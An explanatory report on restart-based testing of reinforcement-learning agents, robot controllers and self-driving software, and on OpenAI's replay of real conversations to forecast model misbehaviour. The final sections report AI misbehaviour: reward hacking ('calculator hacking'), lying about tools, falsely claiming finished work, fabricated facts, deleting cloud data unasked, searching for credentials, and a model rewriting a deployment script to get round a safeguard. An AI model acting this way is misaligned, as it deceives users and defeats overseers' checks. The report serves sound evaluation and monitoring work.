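Recordings of the SAC agents suggest a physical reason for the failures. Each agent balances by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which varies from agent to agent, so an agent that takes over has to shift from the previous agent's posture to its own while running. The timing of the failures fits this explanation. Among SAC agents in Humanoid, 21% had fallen within 50 steps of the handover, 31% within 100, and 38% within the full 500.

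In Humanoid, the states from which SAC agents fell were not bad positions in general, since the strangers went on to earn slightly more reward, on average, from those states than from the ones where SAC agents coped. The strangers' speed may partly explain the falls. Lan and colleagues also collected states from SAC agents trained with randomly chosen settings, and the failure rate of the ordinary SAC agents dropped from 38.0% to 16.6%. They suggest that some of the new strangers were worse runners and that a slower body is easier to take over. If so, keeping only the best half of each stranger's runs helped ensure that the states were recoverable but probably also made the test harder.

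The 81.6% therefore depends on which stranger agents supplied the states, and weaker or slower ones could have lowered it. It also doesn't measure how often agents fail in normal use, since a robot that always starts from the same standing position would never have to take over from another agent.

### Practising from old states

If agents fail because their experience is narrow, wider experience should help. Lan and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first trained extra SAC agents and had a new agent begin about 90% of its training runs from states those agents had reached. With 16 extra agents, the failure rate on SAC strangers in Humanoid fell from 38.0% to 13.2%. With only one, it rose to 55.7%, possibly because the new agent overfitted to that one agent's runs. A serious drawback is that using 16 extra agents takes about 17 times as much training.

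Their main remedy, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, needs no other agents. An agent moves differently early in training than later, so its own old states can substitute for a stranger's. During training, the method saves states that led to high reward over the next 50 steps, which suggests that the agent can recover from them. About 90% of new runs then begin from a saved state and last only 100 steps, since most failures come soon after a takeover. The method chooses each starting state by drawing five candidates and taking the one from which the agent expects the least reward. Low expected reward tends to indicate states from which the agent will fail. In Humanoid, SAC agents' estimates averaged 103 for SAC strangers' states from which they fell, 305 for those they survived and 590 for states from their own runs.

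With this training, the failure rate on SAC strangers in Humanoid fell to 5.8%, and performance from the normal start did not suffer. The failure rate was 19.7% when the agent restarted from saved states picked at random, and still 34.1% when it learned from all its past experience but did not restart from any of it. So the benefit came from acting again from old states, especially unfamiliar ones, and not just from learning from stored experience.

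The remedy only partly works, since agents trained with it still failed from a quarter of the Humanoid states reached by the robust PPO variant. In Hopper, the more resource-intensive method did better, failing from 2.6% of states reached by unfamiliar SAC agents, compared with 9.8% for the other method. Lan and colleagues also set one parameter differently for Humanoid than for the other two bodies, and their appendix compares values of that parameter on the relay test. With the Humanoid setting, the Hopper failure rate would have been 14.1%, so some of the reported improvement may come from tuning to the test.

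### Varied starts in newer robot control

Newer robot controllers are much larger and learn from more varied data, but they can still be sensitive to where they start. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It varied seven aspects of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, including the arm's initial pose and the lighting. Changing the initial pose cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 37.2% and π0's from 94.2% to 6.6%. Changing the lighting cut them only to 85.8% and 79.6%.

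A year later the gap is smaller but still large. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeds on 96.75% of the standard LIBERO trials and 60.77% of those with a changed initial pose. None of Fei and colleagues' ten models exceeded 50.3% with changed poses. *RoboSeed* cautions that the types of change differ in difficulty, so we can't conclude from these figures that the starting pose is a greater weakness than, for example, the camera angle.

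These tests are related to relay-evaluation but differ from it because the designers altered the pose at the start of a task. No earlier agent has acted, and no other agent's success shows that the state is recoverable. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses starting states closer to those an agent has reached. In BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms, a pretrained agent first makes 100 runs to find which rooms it can reach. The test then places the agent under study at ten random positions in each of those rooms.

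The concern about memorised sequences also persists. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) finds that, in experiments on flying through gates at speed, agents trained on a single track appear to discover one rewarding sequence of states and actions and overfit to it. A generalist agent was only 14.5% slower than these specialists.

Some developers now build varied starts into training from the outset. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) train a simulated robot arm on tasks such as screwing a leg into a table. Training runs begin with the hand approaching the object, next to it, already holding it, or touching it when it is almost in place. Without human demonstrations to copy, the robot learns how to get from one of these situations to the next. In one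 task, it learned to flip a drawer over repeatedly and push it into the cabinet without getting a firm grip on it. Yin and colleagues report that the resulting controllers succeed from a much wider range of starts than earlier methods, and that on a real robot they keep retrying after a failed attempt.

Generating states this way can produce impossible ones, such as a hand that overlaps a table leg. Yin and colleagues found that invalid starts can cause unphysical behaviour and destabilise learning. They therefore check each state for collisions, run the simulator for a few steps to see whether the objects settle, and discard the states that fail. A state that passes is physically possible, but a robot might never reach it from a normal start. The check also requires a physics simulator, and no comparable tool exists for deciding whether a conversation could have happened.

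## What has self-driving testing learned from restarting recorded drives?

A physics simulator can restore a robot's exact position and then compute what follows from any movement. Developers of self-driving cars usually have only recordings of drives on public roads, which show just one course of events. If the tested software does something that the recorded driver didn't, nobody knows for certain how other people would have responded. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem and measured how well the methods that need less computation agree with a full simulation.

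### From a recording to a test

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, did much of its early testing with a trained operator behind the wheel. When the operator took over from the software, Waymo wanted to know whether the car would otherwise have hit something. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company finds out:

1. Choose the moment at which the operator took over.
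2. Load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at that moment into a simulator, along with the recorded sensor data.
3. Let the software drive, and calculate how the car would have moved over the next few seconds.
4. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.

Schwall and colleagues argue that these tests are much more realistic than fully synthetic ones because everything before the takeover really happened. Their data cover 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 miles without, all around Phoenix, Arizona. Over 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts, and there were 18 real ones, so most of the contacts that Waymo reported came from restarts.

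For these figures, Waymo reran each event with the software the car was using at the time. Its engineers had since learned from those events, so results for the newest version could have been misleading.

### Why the recording stops fitting

To put numbers on an example from Schwall and colleagues, suppose a test car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The software detects a pedestrian near a crosswalk and starts to brake. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so she takes over and keeps the car at its original speed, and the driver behind has no reason to slow down.

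In the restart, the software keeps braking, say at 3 metres per second squared, while the recorded follower carries on at 15 metres per second. After $t$ seconds, the gap between them in metres is

$$
20 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\,t^2,
$$

which reaches zero after about 3.7 seconds. By then the test car has slowed to 4 metres per second, and the simulator registers a crash with a speed difference of 11 metres per second (25 mph).

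A real driver in the following car would have braked. If the follower brakes equally hard but one second later, the cars stop five metres apart. If the delay is 1.5 seconds, the follower hits the test car at about 4 metres per second. The test result therefore depends on the reaction time assumed for the following driver.

When Waymo finds an overlap, it replaces the recorded road user with a model of how people try to avoid collisions, calibrated on real crashes and near-crashes. The model gives a single response to each situation. Real reaction times vary, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that this variation can determine whether a collision happens. They call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

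Recorded vehicles behind the tested car cause problems in other simulators too. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a public simulator that uses real drives, cites earlier work in which most interventions in simulation happened because recorded vehicles could not react, for example when they drove into the tested car. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on the same recordings, works around this by not blaming the tested car when another vehicle hits it from behind, but notes that this gives little importance to the scene behind the car. A car that braked sharply for no reason could therefore escape a penalty.

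The recorded camera images also no longer match the tested car's position once it leaves the recorded path. If the car is a metre to the left of the recorded one, the images show the road from the wrong place. nuPlan does not correct them. It gives the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) a map and the positions of nearby objects, so nuPlan can't test software that drives directly from camera images.

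Each of the main remedies gives up some realism:

| Method | Other road users | Camera images | Time simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the plan with the human's path | Play no part | Real | None |
| Short rollout of one plan | Follow the recording | Real, from the first moment only | 4 seconds |
| Views rendered in advance | Simulated vehicles, recorded pedestrians | Real at first, then artificial | Two runs of 4 seconds |
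| Full simulation in nuPlan | Recorded, or simulated vehicles with recorded pedestrians | None | Usually 15 seconds |

### Traffic that reacts

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on nuPlan, describes simulated drivers that start at the recorded positions and speeds and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording because their behaviour is harder to model.

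Simulated drivers can brake for the tested car, but they don't drive quite like the people they replace. *CaRL* (2025) shows the effect by testing the human driver's recorded path. The same path scored 93.5 out of 100 among recorded vehicles but 80.3 among simulated ones, probably because the simulated drivers moved differently from the real ones and the replayed human could not adjust.

The choice of traffic also affects how planners compare. In *CaRL*, a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scores 90 in recorded traffic and 83 in simulated traffic, while PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, stays above 92 in both. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-following drivers with ones that learned from data. It reports that the traffic is more human-like and that the new benchmark shows the advantages of learned planners more clearly.

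The simulated traffic therefore needs testing too, as does any simulated tool that returns results to a restarted software agent. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) present a benchmark for this in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* and say they know of no earlier one. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), that year's winning entry, describes the task. A model receives about one second of recorded movement and must produce 32 different versions of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 road users. The realism score covers speed, acceleration, distance to other objects, collisions and driving off the road.

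Montali and colleagues want simulated road users to respond to anything the tested car might do. A recording shows only how people responded to what the recorded car did, so it is weaker evidence of how they would react to a car that behaves strangely.

### How well do cheaper tests agree with full simulation?

The simplest test measures the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. This penalises a safe plan that differs from the human's, such as changing lanes a little later. *NAVSIM* cites a model that matched the best scores on this measure by extrapolating from the car's own motion, without using any information about its surroundings.

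*NAVSIM* instead has the planner make a single four-second plan from real camera images. A simulator carries out the plan while all other road users move as they did in the recording, and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. The planner receives no further images, so the simulator doesn't have to create any, but the planner also can't correct its plan along the way.

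*NAVSIM* also filtered the starting moments. It removed those where a car could score above 80% just by keeping its speed and direction. It also removed those where the human driver scored below 80%, so that each remaining start has an acceptable solution. After filtering, the score for keeping speed and direction fell from 79% to 22%, while the human score rose from 91% to 95%. A score on this test therefore does not estimate how well a planner handles ordinary driving.

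The designers compared the short test with nuPlan's full simulation on 151 planners. For every type of planner, the short test's scores tracked the full simulation better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. But a high score in the short test doesn't guarantee one in the full simulation, where errors can accumulate. Agreement improved when the full simulation lasted only four seconds, like the short test, so part of the discrepancy comes from what happens after that point. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a newer driving model, notes the same limitation.

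#### Views prepared in advance

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a second set of starts to test whether a car can recover after it drifts off the recorded path. They use a three-dimensional reconstruction of the recorded scene to create camera views from positions around where the human driver was after four seconds. These positions are spaced every half metre up to two metres to either side, and every five metres along the road as far as the car could plausibly have travelled. They take the heading and recent movement for each start from similar human drives, and discard any start that already involves a violation, such as a collision or a position off the road.

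The planner first makes a plan from the real start, and the simulator works out where that plan would take the car. The planner then makes a new plan from each of the prepared positions. Positions near the endpoint of the first plan count most. If $x^i$ is a prepared position and $\hat{x}$ is that endpoint, the weight is

$$
w^i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x^i - \hat{x}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),
$$

divided by the sum of all the weights. Cao and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 0.1. If distances are in metres, a position half a metre from the endpoint counts 29% as much as one exactly on it, and a position one metre away counts 0.7% as much. The final score is the score from the real start multiplied by this weighted average.

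The weighting approximates a test from the states the planner itself would reach, even though the images existed before the planner ran. The approximation is worse when the planner ends up far from all the prepared positions. Since the weights always add up to one, the nearest position can dominate the score even if it is several metres away.

Across 83 planners, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with full-simulation scores, compared with 0.83 for a test from the real start alone. The share of the variation in full-simulation scores that each test accounted for ($R^2$) was 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. Each scenario needed 13 plans on average, compared with 80 for an eight-second full simulation. But the planners received the positions of objects directly, as nuPlan requires, so these results don't show how well the method works for software that drives from the artificial images.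 Cao and colleagues also don't claim that the scores predict performance on real roads.

A separate test checked the artificial images using LTF, a camera-based planner trained only on real images. LTF scored 62.3 on real images from the recorded positions and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions. From the displaced positions, its score dropped to 44.2, so most of the drop comes from the change of position, not from flaws in the images.

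Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar positions, but some of the positions may be harder. PDM-Closed needs no camera images or training data, yet its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 98.8 to 90.6. LTF's score fell by a similar amount, from 79.5 to 70.2.

Some newer simulators create images throughout the drive. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses HUGSIM in addition to the tests by Cao and colleagues. HUGSIM updates the scene after every step and lets other vehicles react. However, *Point as Skeleton* (2026) points out that simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene are most reliable near the recorded path. The images may therefore be least reliable after a serious driving error, when a tester most wants to see whether the car recovers.

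### Replaying fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company can't wait for its test cars to record them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, used police files instead. They began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Records were available for 92, and the road had since changed at the site of one. Waymo's software replaced a human driver only in light vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, which left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that the work was for Waymo or what the study was about.

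The study separates initiators, whose unexpected action led to the crash, from responders, who had to react to it. If one driver runs a red light and hits another, the first is the initiator.

The tester could have the software take over the human's car a few seconds before impact. But the human may have been driving 20 mph over the speed limit, which Waymo's software is designed not to do. If the software takes over earlier and obeys the limit, it may reach the junction at a different time and miss the other car by luck.

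Scanlon and colleagues let the software drive normally from well before the other vehicle came within sensor range, so its own driving determined its speed and position when the danger arose. They adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The simulated other driver never braked or swerved, even if the real one did, so the crash was generally harder to avoid.

The software avoided all 52 crashes in the initiator's place. In the responder's place, it avoided 32 of 39, including 20 in which it did not need to brake or swerve urgently. It reduced the severity of four others. The remaining three were unchanged, and in all three another vehicle hit the car from behind.

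The perfect score for initiators is not very surprising. The human initiators had mostly run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without leaving enough room, and software that reliably follows the rules of the road won't do those things. Scanlon and colleagues warn that self-driving software may cause different kinds of crashes, which human crash records can't reveal.

The responder results depend on reconstructions that leave out most of the surrounding traffic. Scanlon and colleagues generally simulated one version of each crash, though the police evidence left some details uncertain. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result. No outcome changed between runs, which shows only that the simulation was repeatable. They acknowledge that some crashes were close enough that small differences in speed or position could have changed the result.

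#### A fairer comparison

Every case in the study is a crash in which a human driver was involved and someone died, so almost any replacement would do better than the original drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues therefore added a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Waymo released this follow-up in 2022, and the engineering society SAE published it in April 2026. It covers the 16 responder cases in which Waymo's software had needed to act urgently. The software prevented 12 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 10 crashes and 84% for the attentive-driver model.

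The model starts with the speed and position the software had before the danger arose, so the comparison isolates the emergency response. A difference of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence of a general advantage, although the software also had the lower injury risk in every case. Waymo (2026) has since announced a new model of human crash avoidance, which it developed with Delft University of Technology and uses to assess its software.

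*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a much broader set of Waymo tests, with more than 13,000 scenarios drawn mainly from an analysis of the company's driving data. Waymo checked whether these scenarios covered the dangers its cars met on the road by reviewing collisions that occurred in simulation when it restarted recorded drives in which an operator had taken over.

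Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has made a similar claim about fatal crashes between Dallas and Houston. According to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023), the company studied 32 crashes and judged 29 relevant to its operations, and its software avoided all 29 in simulation. But Aurora's software replaced the vehicle that initiated each crash, and Waymo's software also avoided every crash in that role.

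When researchers generate crash scenarios instead of reconstructing them, the other drivers may behave unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, but in scenarios from two existing generators, the other vehicle mostly accelerates into the conflict with the tested car. Failing to avoid such a vehicle may be weak evidence of how the self-driving software would cope with a human driver who makes a mistake and then tries to stop.

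## Can replaying real conversations predict how a new model will misbehave?

Replaying real conversations can partly predict how a new model will misbehave. OpenAI's deployment simulation has an unreleased model respond to real conversations that users had with an older one. When a kind of misbehaviour is about to become much more or much less common, the replays usually predict the direction of the change correctly. The forecast rates are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, but a few are wrong by a factor of ten or more. In a blind test on GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than guessing that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

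Replayed conversations have the same weakness as replayed drives, because the recorded user was responding to a different system. OpenAI ends each replay after one reply, so nobody has to guess what the user would have said next.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues published the method in June 2026. An earlier description, from December 2025, called it "production evaluations". After the new model replies to the sampled conversations, OpenAI runs an automated audit of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour it doesn't yet track. It adds any important ones to its list and writes instructions for a grader, a language model that labels each reply. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags.

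After release, OpenAI runs the same grader, with the same instructions, on real conversations with the new model. If it changed the grader in between, a difference between forecast and outcome could come from the grader rather than the model.

Williams and colleagues tried this on four "Thinking" models in the GPT-5 series, which reason privately before they reply. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

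The sample leaves out much real use. OpenAI excluded users who don't share their data, temporary chats, its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, its coding agent Codex, and software that uses the models through the API. It also excluded conversations with attached files because its system couldn't process them. The results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations and don't cover, for example, a shop's support agent built on the API.

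The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern honesty and effort, such as lying about what a tool returned, falsely claiming to have finished work, or asking for needless confirmation. For these nine, the grader also read the model's private reasoning, since the final reply may not show whether the model knew its claim was false.

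### Two rival forecasts

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than simpler ones, and Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two alternatives. One is the previous model's rate, which takes no extra work to produce. For GPT-5.4, this means assuming that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with GPT-5.2.

The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. If a new model gives more unsafe replies to them than its predecessor did, the forecast is that the problem will get worse. Turning the result into a rate takes another step. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the line

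$$
\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta
$$

to the three earlier models, where $x$ is a model's failure rate on the challenging prompts and $q$ is its rate in real traffic. They then read off the value for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this is not a strong competitor. It also covers only nine of the 20 categories.

The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release and before its main measurements began. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After looking, the team found that it had made two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. One was in the calculation for the Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error, in which the team entered GPT-5.2's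 rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

The table shows the number of categories in which each set of forecasts beat the other. The p-values come from a test on the average score, and a low value means luck is an unlikely explanation for the simulation's lead.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
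| Revised, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation's forecasts were never clearly better than using the previous model's rate. There is stronger evidence that it beats the Challenging Prompts, but the difference was not significant for the forecasts the team filed before release. Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

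### Will a problem get better or worse?

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the Challenging Prompts did. Across the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts got it right in seven.

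One of the 12 is help with violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.1, where the challenging prompts predicted the wrong direction of change. In the replays, the rate fell from 26.1 to 14.3 per 100,000, as it did in real traffic. The one wrong forecast was for disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2. The replays predicted a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

The comparison of 12 with seven slightly overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the prompts, and the resulting tie counts as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the Challenging Prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

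These 13 cases also come from three launches, although Williams and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong presents the 92% as a result of the GPT-5.4 study. Only four of the cases are from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. For the other nine, the real rates were already available when the team ran the analysis.

Direction is easier to predict than rate partly because OpenAI compares two simulations, one of the old model and one of the new. If the simulations consistently underestimate a behavior, the bias largely cancels. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0, and for GPT-5.4 it was 36.5 when the real rate was 63.4. Both simulated rates are much too low, but they correctly suggest that little had changed. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated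 rate to the old one would have given a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real rate than 36.5.

### How often will it happen?

Across the three launches and all 20 categories, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate well. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the simulated rates and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

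The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's summary of the study gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour's true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The GPT-5.4 results below, per 100,000 replies, show how much the error varied.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
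| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was best at predicting lying about tools. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast was within 5% of the outcome. A forecast based on GPT-5.2's rate would have missed the increase. For fabricated facts, however, GPT-5.2's rate was a much better guide.

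To combine such results into one test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the grader flags $K$ replies out of $N$, the score is

$$
-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big),
$$

and lower is better. An error of a given factor costs more when the behaviour is common. Forecasting a third of the true rate costs about a hundred times as much at 300 per 100,000 as it does at 3.

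A few common categories therefore largely determine how the simulation compares with the previous model's rate. Most of the simulation's gains came from lying about tools, but its losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking offset them. Excluding fabricated facts alone would put the simulation ahead on average, so the result is closer to a tie than a defeat. OpenAI has since said that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others, so that category is a poor basis for deciding the comparison.

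Williams and colleagues give two reasons for the tie. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rate was already a good prediction, and the simulation has a fairly constant bias that matters most when the real rate changes little. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less.

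OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a launch, but selecting them afterwards favours the simulation, because they are by definition the categories where the old rate was wrong. Before a launch, nobody knows which categories those will be. The simulation is probably more useful as a warning that something has changed than as a replacement for the old rate everywhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate but not the comparison in which the simulation did not come out ahead.

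### Calculator hacking

The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation and then acts as if it had done a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means getting credit in training for something that looks like the desired behaviour but isn't. The main worry is that the user believes the model has looked something up when it hasn't.

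Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it is Williams and colleagues' main evidence that replays can reveal new problems. They later ran their automated audit on GPT-5.1's replies to old GPT-5 conversations, and they report that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release. GPT-5 had not behaved this way, so the recorded conversations contained no examples for GPT-5.1 to copy. An ordinary user question was enough to trigger the behaviour.

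This result is useful, but it is only one case. OpenAI says that calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so it was relatively easy to find. The company also knew about it before running this test. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited. For GPT-5.4, their audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit works as they assume, this rules out only new kinds that occur more than about three times in 100,000 replies.

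Finding a behaviour is easier than estimating its rate. The simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a launch team that trusted the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but the rate roughly tripled.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations are out of date or because the simulation differs from the real product. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could separate these two causes by having the model answer conversations from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's.

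Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the misbehaviour rate when model $X$ answers conversations that users had with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the real rate of model $X$. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

$$
\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}
=
\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{older prefixes}}
\times
\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{test environment}}.
$$

The first ratio compares different sets of conversations, with the same model and environment. The second compares simulated replies with real ones, using conversations from the same deployment. The two effects can partly cancel. If older prefixes double the rate and the environment cuts it to a third, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

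For most of the worst forecasts, the environment caused more of the error than the older prefixes did. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Older prefixes can therefore explain only a small part of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment must have made the behaviour look at least eight times too rare.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are another possible cause, since a web search today may not return what it returned when the user asked. Both would fit calculator hacking, which requires the browser tool. If the simulation offers the tool differently, or the tool responds differently, the behaviour could almost disappear without any change in the model.

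Older prefixes, by contrast, may add relatively little error when the two models are closely related. People probably asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as they had asked GPT-5.2 a few weeks earlier. More recent conversations might reduce this error further. But the result is weak evidence about a model that people use very differently, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to sudden jumps in what models can do.

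The split also lets a developer check the environment before a launch. The developer can have the current model answer its own recorded conversations and compare its misbehaviour rates there with its known rates. Apart from noise, any large difference must come from the environment, so the developer can look for the fault before relying on forecasts for the next model.

### Forecasts since June 2026

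OpenAI now replays real conversations to predict how a new model will misbehave. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the July release, describes a test in which GPT-5.5 answered its own old conversations. The median error from the environment was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

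In the card, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 did. It expects sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unsafe responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expects Sol to misrepresent completed work about 30% less often and to conceal uncertainty about 10% less often. OpenAI tested each category separately, with up to a 10% chance of detecting a change where there was none, so one or two of these changes may not be real.

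The replays showed no calculator hacking in Sol. The simulation used for the GPT-5.4 forecast hid this behaviour, so the result is reassuring only if the newer simulation no longer does.

According to the card, OpenAI also could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates, because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing them. OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons in future cards, which readers need in order to judge whether its forecasts were right.

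OpenAI has also started to replay its own employees' coding sessions, with a second model simulating the tools. These replays suggested that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company found an increase of similar size. This is some evidence that replays can predict what coding agents do, but it comes from only one company.

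In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol and the next flagship, Astra, each continued the same 54,218 coding tasks. Graders found 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code, and a safeguard blocked the deployment. Astra rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again.

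However, the possibility of a test appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's. Astra also searched for login credentials more often than Sol, even though it did better overall.

### What a single graded reply can miss

In the kettle case, a customer asks where the refund is, and the new model replies that the money is on its way. The grader may flag this as a claim the model hasn't checked, but the replay ends with that reply, so it can't show whether the model would check the ledger when the customer objects or repeat the claim more confidently. Adding further turns didn't improve the forecasts in Williams and colleagues' early experiments, but those forecasts were about the rate of bad replies, not how a conversation ends.

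Some harms, plausibly including encouraging a user to depend on the model, may also build up over several replies. In a replay, the older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the new one has had no chance to build that dependence. This could explain why GPT-5.4 encouraged such reliance three times as often as the simulation had forecast, but so could faults in the environment. OpenAI separately tests long conversations on such subjects, using simulated users who are deliberately difficult.

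The rates also depend on the grader, especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. That adds 10 false cases per 100,000 replies, which is about the total real rate in several of the categories. Since the same grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast and the outcome could match closely even if most of the flagged replies were errors. A close match shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the grader is right.

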